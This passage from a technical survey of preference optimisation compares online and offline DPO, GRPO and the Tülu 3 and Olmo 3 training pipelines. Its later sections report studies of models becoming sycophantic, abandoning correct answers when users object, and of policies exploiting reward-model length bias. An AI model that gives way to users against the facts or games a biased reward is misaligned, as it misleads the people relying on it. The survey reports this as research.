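However, online DPO loses most of the time saved over PPO, because it has to generate responses during training, which is the slowest part of PPO. It also can't compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities before training starts, because the responses don't exist yet.

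### Choosing better samples before training

An early experiment changed where the responses came from without any online training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argued that since DPO tries to estimate the optimal policy, its pairs should ideally come from that policy. Nobody has the optimal policy, but a reward model makes it possible to imitate its samples. The SFT policy writes many candidates, and the program accepts each one with probability

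$$\exp\!\big((r-r_{\max})/\beta\big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet accepted. In the three-response example with beta at 1, the acceptance probabilities are 14%, 37% and 100%. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rescaling gives 28%, 38% and 34%, which is exactly the optimum in the earlier table. As beta approaches zero, only the highest-scoring candidate survives, so the procedure turns into best-of-n sampling. A larger beta puts less trust in the reward model.

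Liu and colleagues fitted an 11-billion-parameter reward model to human comparisons. They then sampled 64 responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter policy and kept eight. They trained the policy on three sets of pairs, using the same DPO loss each time. They used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, to compare each system's responses with the target responses from the fine-tuning data, and human raters picked the best of the three systems.

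| Source of the pairs | Summaries: win rate, PaLM 2-L | Summaries: chosen as best by people | Dialogue: win rate, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue: chosen as best by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| SFT policy, labelled by the reward model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Rejection sampling, labelled by the reward model | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

On dialogue, most of the gain in win rate came from replacing the dataset's responses with the policy's own. On summaries, the same replacement barely changed the automatic score, and people chose the resulting model's summaries less often than those of the model trained on the original pairs. The original summaries may already have been close to what the policy would write.

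The reward model was 14 times as large as the policy, so the use of a larger model to label the new pairs may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because an 11-billion-parameter policy still improved on dialogue, from 52.8% with the original pairs to 66.8% with its own samples and 70.3% with rejection sampling. All three datasets stayed fixed during training, so the experiment measures the benefit of starting with suitable responses, not of refreshing them.

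### Judges that label during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made the whole process online by having the current policy generate two responses at every training step and a language model judge pick the better one. In human evaluations on several tasks, the method beat both offline preference training and RLHF. Changing the judge's instructions also changes what the policy learns, without a new round of data collection. The method doesn't depend on DPO's loss, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* lists IPO and SLiC as alternatives.

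A judge can add information that the original preference labels lack, so comparing online and offline training isolates the effect of fresh samples only if both use the same source of labels.

The model being trained can also be the judge, so a stronger outside model is not necessary. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work on self-rewarding models, which judge their own responses and then learn from them with iterative DPO. But if a model mistakenly favors long answers when judging, for example, it can learn to write longer answers.

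Pairwise labels also omit how much better one response is than the other. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the judge for numerical scores instead and used them to weight supervised fine-tuning. They report that AI scores agreed with people more often than AI preferences did, and that their method outperformed the one from Guo and colleagues. This suggests that even with fresh samples, the pairwise loss isn't the best use of a judge, although He, Zhao and colleagues were evaluating their own method.

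### Explanations that failed

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches without giving online training extra preference labels. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. For the online policy, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge fresh samples. Both policies used the IPO loss and, in most runs, had 770 million parameters.

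At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline method had the benefit of a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online method used one fixed configuration. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap:

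| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on the Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are poor at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation among offline runs |
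| Losses that push rejected responses down are at fault | Fine-tune on the better of two responses | The gap mostly remained, again except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test shuffles the order of the saved pairs. Training offline on them in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, because the updates are the same. Shuffling changes only when the policy trains on each pair, but on most datasets it removed much of the benefit, though a little shuffling did no harm. Pairs apparently help most when the policy could still plausibly generate their responses, and slightly outdated pairs remain useful.

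In the ranking test, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly, yet wrote better responses. Online policies never train on the original pairs, so they aren't optimized to rank them well. But the separate preference model was more accurate than either kind of policy, so part of the online advantage may come from its more accurate judgments. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that an ordinary reward model learns more from scarce data than DPO's implicit reward does.

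In further offline runs, pairing responses from the SFT model with responses from an early online policy worked better than pairing the early policy's responses with the final policy's, even though the second set contained better responses. A large contrast in quality didn't help when both responses were far from what the starting model would write. The original pairs were hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had trained on both responses in every pair and so wrote similar responses.

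These were small models by current standards, and the loss was IPO, so the size of the gap may differ for DPO on a larger model. The experiment is still strong evidence that the timing of the data matters, because the online policy learned from the same preference labels.

### Where the good responses lie

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and on language models. It concluded that on-policy sampling helps most when the reference model is unlikely to produce the highest-reward responses. When the model is already likely to produce them, offline supervised training can work well.

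Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts. About 0.2% of sampled pairs then contain one, so a fixed dataset of 10,000 pairs would have about 20 examples. If learning from somewhat better answers raises the probability to 5%, nearly 10% of new pairs contain one. Online training can use these new examples, while the fixed dataset still has only about 20.

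Tajwar and colleagues found that lowering the probability of poor responses, as DPO does, helps under similar conditions, and that this benefit adds to the benefit of fresh sampling. Supervised training on good responses spreads probability over all of them, while reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses concentrate it on a subset and so move probability away from poor responses faster.

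Kim and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of the loss. If a policy could adjust each response independently, a DPO update would raise the probability of a response that wins against its competitors more often than the policy predicts, and lower the probability of one that wins less often. The update would give no signal about a response that never appeared in the data.

They also tested the practical version on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. Their baseline was DPO on UltraFeedback. In the next run, they replaced each chosen response with the best of several samples from the starting model, as scored by a reward model. The last run continued from the resulting policy and used that policy's best samples as the chosen responses. Each new policy won only 52% to 53% of comparisons with the previous one, though the last policy won 58.6% against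 the baseline. Only the chosen responses were freshly sampled, so a fully online run might have gained more.

The better responses in Kim and colleagues' data came from the model they were about to train, so those responses were both good and likely under that model. Their result therefore need not contradict that of Tang and colleagues, who gained little from high-quality responses.

### Online DPO against GRPO

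By 2025, many developers had replaced PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant that samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward. Like online DPO, GRPO needs no value network, so avoiding one is no longer a reason to choose online DPO over reinforcement learning.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response. For general requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The offline pairs also came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and were labelled by the same program and reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended this kind of data for ordinary DPO, and the policy differed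 from the model that generated it only because of the policy's own training.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
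| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new samples every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The first two columns are percentages of problems solved. Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark like AlpacaEval 2. (The paper's own table has two of its column headings swapped, as a later table with some of the same scores makes clear.)

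Neither online DPO nor GRPO is a clear winner. They are less than a point apart on both mathematics tests. The standard errors on MATH-500 are over a point, and they leave out variation between training runs because they come from repeated answers by one finished model. On the chat tests, DPO led on AlpacaEval with both judges. On Arena-Hard, DPO led by five points with the older GPT-4 as judge, while GRPO led by four with GPT-4o.

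The gap between offline and online DPO is much larger than any of these differences, but fresh samples may not account for all of it. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes. Offline DPO presumably trained on the same pairs in every pass, while online DPO trained on new ones, so the online runs also had far more distinct data. In mathematics, where over 250,000 problems were available, the gap was only five points on MATH-500. The online math runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run didn't. That difference can't explain the gap on chat, where every run kept the reference model frozen.

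Semi-online DPO did about as well as the fully online version on most tests. For mathematics, generating new responses every 100 updates was enough, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling did no harm. This interval makes training more efficient, because separate machines can generate all the responses for the next 100 updates in parallel. For chat, 100 updates meant three passes through the prompts, and training at that interval was too unstable to use.

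### Why the two algorithms behave alike

With fresh samples, the updates of DPO and GRPO have nearly the same form. Suppose $k$ of $n$ responses to a problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, and $g_i$ the average over the incorrect ones. Leaving out its KL penalty, GRPO moves the policy in the direction

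$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,\big(g_c-g_i\big)$$

When all the margins are zero, DPO averaged over every pair of a correct and an incorrect response moves the model in the direction $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(g_c-g_i)$. GRPO moves it in the same direction for a single problem, but the two methods weight problems differently. With eight responses per problem, GRPO multiplies $g_c-g_i$ by 2 if half are correct and by 0.875 if only one is, while DPO multiplies it by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ in both cases.

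Ordinary online DPO uses one random pair, which gives a noisier estimate of the same direction. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging over all pairs and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, but neither change made a substantial difference.

The margins normally grow during training, which lowers the weight DPO gives each pair. But if the reference model is a copy of the current policy at every update, every margin stays at zero and the weight stays at 0.5. DPO then loses the decline in weight that had kept it from collapsing like the unlikelihood baseline of 2023. Fresh sampling partly makes up for this, because the policy seldom generates responses that are already very unlikely, so training seldom pushes their probability down further.

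### What fresh samples don't fix

Online DPO was often unstable, and some runs suddenly diverged. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that limits step size when gradients are tiny. In mathematics runs with a frozen reference model, the policy also tended to learn to write extremely short answers, and its accuracy fell. This happened because the starting model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones.

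In the chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher. The researchers selected checkpoints by a score corrected for length, which limits the effect on the final comparison but doesn't remove the reward model's bias during training.

Online training on mathematics, with either DPO or GRPO, also made the policy much less varied, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Adding an entropy bonus didn't reliably prevent this. The decline fits the toy model of Kim and colleagues, in which accuracy rises as variety falls, and it could make later exploration harder.

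Likelihood displacement was mild by comparison. The chosen responses lost little probability in the mathematics runs, and adding a likelihood term like Llama 3's didn't help. Fresh pairs aren't safe in general, though, since training models on pairs of their own responses reduced refusals in earlier experiments by Razin and colleagues. Those pairs could contain two polite refusals, which don't differ the way a correct and an incorrect solution do.

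Even with fresh samples, a policy can also improve on the reward while losing abilities the reward doesn't measure. Online DPO on general requests alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The same policy scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 43.5 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 67.2% on MATH-500. The remedy was to broaden the reward. Training on general and math prompts together, each with its own reward, produced 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

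Sampling also gives no training signal when every response to a problem is wrong, because DPO then has no pair to train on and GRPO's advantages are all zero. Hard programming problems come close to this case, and Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO, which refreshed its samples only between rounds, failed on them. Lanchantin and colleagues included no programming task, so it remains open whether refreshing the samples more often would prevent this failure.

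## DPO as a step before reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

DPO was the last training stage for Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, and added a reinforcement learning stage after DPO. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this stage, in which a program supplies the reward. The institute kept this order for its Olmo 3 models a year later.

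DPO is used more narrowly in this arrangement, mostly for qualities that need a judge, such as the clarity of an explanation. A program can check a sum or count paragraphs, but not assess clarity. Reinforcement learning starts from the model DPO produces, so a fault introduced during DPO may remain after training ends.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Lambert and colleagues used about 939,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, they built preference pairs much as Zephyr's developers had from UltraFeedback, but with answers from a newer pool of 22 models and ratings from GPT-4o. This gave 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

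Adding partly on-policy pairs, in which one of the two answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, raised the average score. Using more prompts also helped, but using more pairs per prompt did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the same answers barely changed the average. The choice of judge also made little difference, with averages between 56.6 and 57.3 across five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

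RLVR used about 30,000 prompts: school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions with checkable constraints like those in IFEval. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and any other response earned 0. PPO then maximised this reward minus the usual KL penalty. The table gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, in that order.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
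|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6, 64.7, 65.1 | 72.6, 76.2, 76.2 | 77.5, 79.6, 80.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5, 42.0, 43.7 | 53.7, 62.3, 63.0 | 63.4, 59.9, 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 76.2, 84.3, 87.6 | 91.1, 93.5, 93.5 | 93.6, 94.2, 95.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8, 81.1, 82.4 | 82.1, 82.6, 83.2 | 82.4, 85.0, 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4, 33.5, 34.5 | 26.3, 49.6, 49.8 | 30.4, 49.8, 51.4 |
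| HumanEval+ (code) | 81.4, 78.6, 79.2 | 87.3, 88.4, 88.0 | 93.3, 93.9, 92.9 |
| Safety | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |

The averages cover twelve benchmarks for the two smaller models and ten for the largest, some of them with different prompts, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

At 8 and 70 billion parameters, DPO produced nearly all of the improvement after supervised fine-tuning. About half of its gain in average score came from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the responses. But DPO also improved mathematics scores far more than RLVR did at these sizes, even though only RLVR checked whether the answers were correct. This may be partly because many of the chosen responses came from models stronger than the one being trained.

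The 405B model's MATH score, by contrast, fell by 3.5 points during DPO and then rose by 7.4 during RLVR. The DPO stage would have looked like a failure if judged by its own scores, so scores measured right after DPO are only a rough guide to its value when another stage follows.

Safety scores fell during DPO at every model size. Most of the safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, though some check whether it answers harmless ones. The drop resembles the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement, but without log-probabilities for these runs, the resemblance only suggests the same cause.

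### Whether reinforcement learning needs DPO first

In one experiment, Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR on GSM8K to an experimental DPO model and to the SFT model it came from, with four strengths of the KL penalty. Both models reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from a stronger model usually gave better test results.

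The difference in distance is weaker evidence for DPO than it looks, because the penalty measures each run's drift from its own starting model. For the run that began with the DPO model, that excludes the distance covered during DPO. The test results are more relevant, but they cover only one task, on which DPO had already raised the score. They don't show how a complete Tülu 3 without DPO would have performed on chat or instruction following.

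A more practical argument for the DPO stage is that it takes less compute. For the 8B model, the final DPO run took 80 H100 GPU-hours, and the final RLVR run took 520. If DPO can deliver most of the improvement for less than a sixth of the compute, it makes sense to run it first, even if reinforcement learning alone could eventually have achieved the same result.

Lambert and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO-style RLHF. They trained a reward model on one of their preference mixtures and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and the DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much compute, not counting the reward model.

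Ivison and colleagues had found the opposite ranking a few months earlier, and several of the same researchers worked on both studies. The new comparison tested PPO less thoroughly. The researchers trained the reward model once, without tuning it, and they acknowledge that more tuning or compute might have raised PPO's score. They concluded that DPO was more efficient for learning preferences and kept PPO for RLVR.

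### A loss that divides by length

The DPO in Tülu 3 isn't quite the DPO of 2023. Its loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

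Dividing by response length removes one easy way to widen the margin. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and the policy raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. With beta at 0.1, the standard loss gives a margin of 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. The normalised loss gives a margin of zero, because the average change per token is the same in both.

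Tülu 3 sets beta to 5, which is looser than the usual 0.1 for a response of ordinary length. Its beta multiplies an average over tokens, while the standard beta multiplies a sum, so the equivalent beta on the unnormalised loss is 5 divided by the length of the response. At 284 tokens, the average in Llama 3's preference data, this is about 0.018. A margin of 1 then requires the two summed log-ratios to differ by 57, compared with 10 under the standard loss with beta at 0.1. The two settings are equivalent only at 50 tokens.

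Normalisation makes the factor in front of the log-ratio depend on the response, so DPO's derivation no longer applies exactly, and the policy that minimises the loss is not in general the one that maximises the RLHF objective.

Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model also has a beta of 5. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) list this value in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which used the model's DPO settings for its experiments. With summed log-ratios, a difference of only 0.2 would already give a margin of 1, and the policy would hardly change. The value therefore suggests that the model used the length-normalised loss.

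The evidence for choosing length-normalised DPO is weaker than its adoption suggests. Lambert and colleagues tried several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7. One run of standard DPO scored 55.2, and two runs of PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5. Six runs of length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3, and it was the only method that clearly beat the starting model in any run.

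The best run, which used length-normalised DPO, made one pass through the data. With three passes and otherwise the same settings, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, lower than standard DPO with three passes. These trials did not include a one-pass run of standard DPO, so the shorter training may explain the win just as well as the normalisation does.

### Learning from the difference between two models

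*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in three main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning so that researchers could study how pretraining data affect that stage.

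The preference data changed more than the loss did. According to Blank and colleagues, the DPO stage for the Instruct model used three kinds of pairs:

- 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the chosen response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one
- 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse response from a pool of 23 open models of very different sizes
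- 10,000 pairs from conversations of several turns

Nobody judged the responses in the first group; they were labelled by which model wrote them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed the idea behind this, the delta learning hypothesis, in 2025. As *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what the model would write itself, as long as the difference is large enough and not obscured by noise.

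This sounds paradoxical, but it follows from the DPO objective. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, as Blank and colleagues point out. Call the two models $C$ and $R$. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

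The policy starts from its own probabilities and shifts them towards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. It doesn't move towards $C$ itself.

Suppose the two models differ only in how often they answer correctly. On one type of question, $C$ is correct 60% of the time, $R$ is correct 30% of the time, and the model in training is already correct 70% of the time. Correct answers are twice as likely under $C$ as under $R$, and wrong answers are 0.57 times as likely. With beta at 1, the optimum multiplies the trained model's odds of a correct answer by 3.5, from 2.3 to 8.2, which raises its success rate from 70% to 89%. Supervised fine-tuning on $C$'s responses would have lowered the success rate towards 60%.

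The same calculation shows why contrast matters. If $R$ also answered correctly 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and the model would learn nothing, however good both sets of responses were. This is why a developer might add very weak models to the pool from which a judge selects, as the Olmo team did.

Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each of the three stages for the Think models. They credit the contrastive pairs with improving reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone achieved, and with preparing the model for reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, they also adjusted the length of the preference data to favour concise answers, and they report that later reinforcement learning improved performance while keeping answers short. This is a sensible use of DPO before RLVR, since a checker that scores only the final answer does not reward brevity.

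### Where single-pair data fell short

Real models differ in much more than correctness. Suppose $C$ uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and $R$ in 20%, while the model in training uses them in 50%. The formula then multiplies the odds of bullet points by 16, which raises their share to 94%. In this example, DPO changes the formatting more than the accuracy because the two models differ more in formatting.

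Curci and colleagues made this objection precise in October 2026. Take any surface feature, such as bullet points, and let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the rates at which the two models produce it. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone will be right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_C-p_R\rvert$$

which is 80% for the bullet points. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair and the bias always points the same way. With a pool of models, a given writer is sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side, so much of the bias cancels out. Some of it remains if good models share a habit, such as writing at greater length.

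Curci and colleagues then tested this on the preference data for an earlier model, OLMo 2 1B. Many models had written the responses in the original pairs, and a language model had judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-4B write all the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. They trained six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version of the data, using the length-normalised loss and searching over learning rates and beta.

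All six models improved on average with the original pairs. With the single-pair data, three got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less. The original data raised the four-benchmark average of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers had designed the prompts, from 38.8% to 43.6%. Across five single-pair datasets, including one that paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B as Olmo 3 did, the model's mean score was 38.6%, almost unchanged from before training.

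The training logs are consistent with this explanation. The models' ranking accuracy was roughly 27 percentage points higher on the single-pair data, but they still performed worse on the benchmarks. In the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. Length can't fully explain the poor results, because training on the OLMo 2 pairs, which showed almost no such bias, also gave poor results. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting marks could separate the chosen from the rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

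The researchers didn't remove the formatting and train again, so they couldn't confirm that it caused the poor results. The original dataset also had two advantages, more models and a judge. To separate their effects, Curci and colleagues built a dataset from nine models without a judge, and used each model's benchmark results to decide which response in a pair to label as chosen.

| Model trained | Average gain, single pairs | Average gain, nine models without a judge |
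|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

More variety helped three of the four models, but the gains remained well below those from the judged data. The judge therefore seems to contribute a good deal as well. (The benchmarks that ranked the nine models also appear in the final evaluation, which could favour this dataset a little.)

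The result undermines the stronger hope that one large and one small model could replace a pool and a judge, but it doesn't contradict Olmo 3 outright. Ettinger and colleagues never relied on single-pair data alone for the Instruct model, and Curci and colleagues cite the Olmo team's finding that the two kinds of pairs complement each other. Curci and colleagues also trained mostly older and smaller chat models, whereas Olmo 3 began DPO right after a large SFT stage.

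### Giving way to the user

Blank and colleagues found a worse problem in Olmo 3 than a preference for bullet points. They measured sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the preference pairs, whereas the preference for bullet points is visible in the data.

In the test, the model first answers a multiple-choice factual question, and the user then objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or by claiming that a textbook gives a different answer. The researchers used eleven such objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer correctly at first. The score is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

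| Model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B after RLVR | 33.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 5.3% |

In Olmo 3, the rate at which the model gave in to users more than doubled during DPO and stayed there during reinforcement learning. That isn't surprising, because a checker of mathematics or code doesn't penalise a model for giving in to a user. In Tülu 3 the rate fell during DPO, so the DPO loss alone doesn't cause the increase.

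DPO made Olmo 3 give way more often to vague objections, but not to objections that name a particular wrong answer, such as "Isn't the answer B?" Blank and colleagues tried six objections of this second kind. The SFT model already gave way to them 97.5% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The DPO model gave way 96.7% of the time and the final model 94.5%.

To find the cause, the researchers retrained the SFT model on parts of the preference data.

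| Further training of the Olmo 3 SFT model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B pairs only | 38.1% |
| The same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

Most of the increase came from the single-pair data. On the same test, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Qwen3-32B was hardly more sycophantic than Olmo 3 had been before DPO, yet Olmo 3 ended up at 38.1%, nearly three times the rate of the model it was learning from. The delta learning formula can explain this result, which imitation can't, because it uses the ratio between the two Qwen3 models' rates, and that ratio is more than 20. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

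However, Qwen3-0.6B gave way 59% of the time when the user named a wrong answer. It may have seemed to stand firm in other cases only because it repeats its earlier answer unless it gets another one to copy. If so, the trait that passed to Olmo 3 could be a general attention to the user's objection, which can lead to giving way.

The pairs contain no obvious source of the behaviour. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the behaviour. Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how far each response endorsed the user's opinion. It found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones, so the data didn't favour agreement in general either.

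Attempts to filter out the responsible pairs failed. A method that compares each pair with the change in the model's internal activations had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce this one. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Training on 10,000 random single-pair examples produced a rate of 14.3%, which rose to 27.3% with 50,000 examples and 33.0% with 100,000.

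Swapping the labels nearly eliminated the behaviour, but it also trained the model to prefer the responses of a far weaker one. Accuracy on the full set of factual questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many answers no longer contained a readable choice. Six other preference losses, including IPO, didn't help and led to rates between 32% and 45%.

Blank and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar rates of sycophancy, or letting a judge choose from a large pool. Their results with Tülu 3 support this advice. When they replaced its judged pairs with responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B to the same prompts, the rate of sycophancy after DPO was 27.0% instead of 7.0%. But DPO on Olmo 3's own judged pairs raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%, perhaps because the larger models that tend to win such comparisons also tend to be more sycophantic.

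The experiments cover models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation, with very short forced answers. Even so, they show a risk that the usual checks on a DPO run would miss. The preference pairs were clean and knowledge scores rose slightly, so only a test of this particular behaviour revealed the change.

### How common the order is

Alibaba's December 2024 technical report on Qwen2.5 describes the same sequence as Tülu 3: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, in this case with GRPO. Its May 2025 report on Qwen3 lists no DPO stage. Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 models by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and trained the smaller ones mainly on the larger models' outputs.

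With Llama 4, Meta moved DPO back to the end of post-training. Its April 2025 announcement describes light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to tidy up response quality. Meta had found that heavy supervised fine-tuning and DPO could constrain the model too much and leave reinforcement learning too little room to explore, which is an argument against DPO as a middle step. The Tülu 3 experiment on GSM8K suggests the opposite, but it used a small model, an easy task and a short run of reinforcement learning. Long runs on hard problems depend much more on exploration, so both observations could be correct.

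By 2026, researchers were treating DPO as the standard step between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, call this sequence the typical recipe for modern language models. They reran it on the Olmo 3 base model with 2.15 million examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts to study whether anyone can detect which texts a model trained on. Curci and colleagues describe DPO as a better foundation for RLVR than supervised fine-tuning alone, citing Olmo 3. Neither group surveyed what developers do. Much of the detailed evidence for this order comes from one institute, whose models are the easiest to study because it publishes its data and every intermediate model.

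The leading closed developers don't publish enough about their post-training data and stages for outsiders to tell whether a model went through DPO, or whether DPO came before or after reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024, post-training data had not been released for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena.
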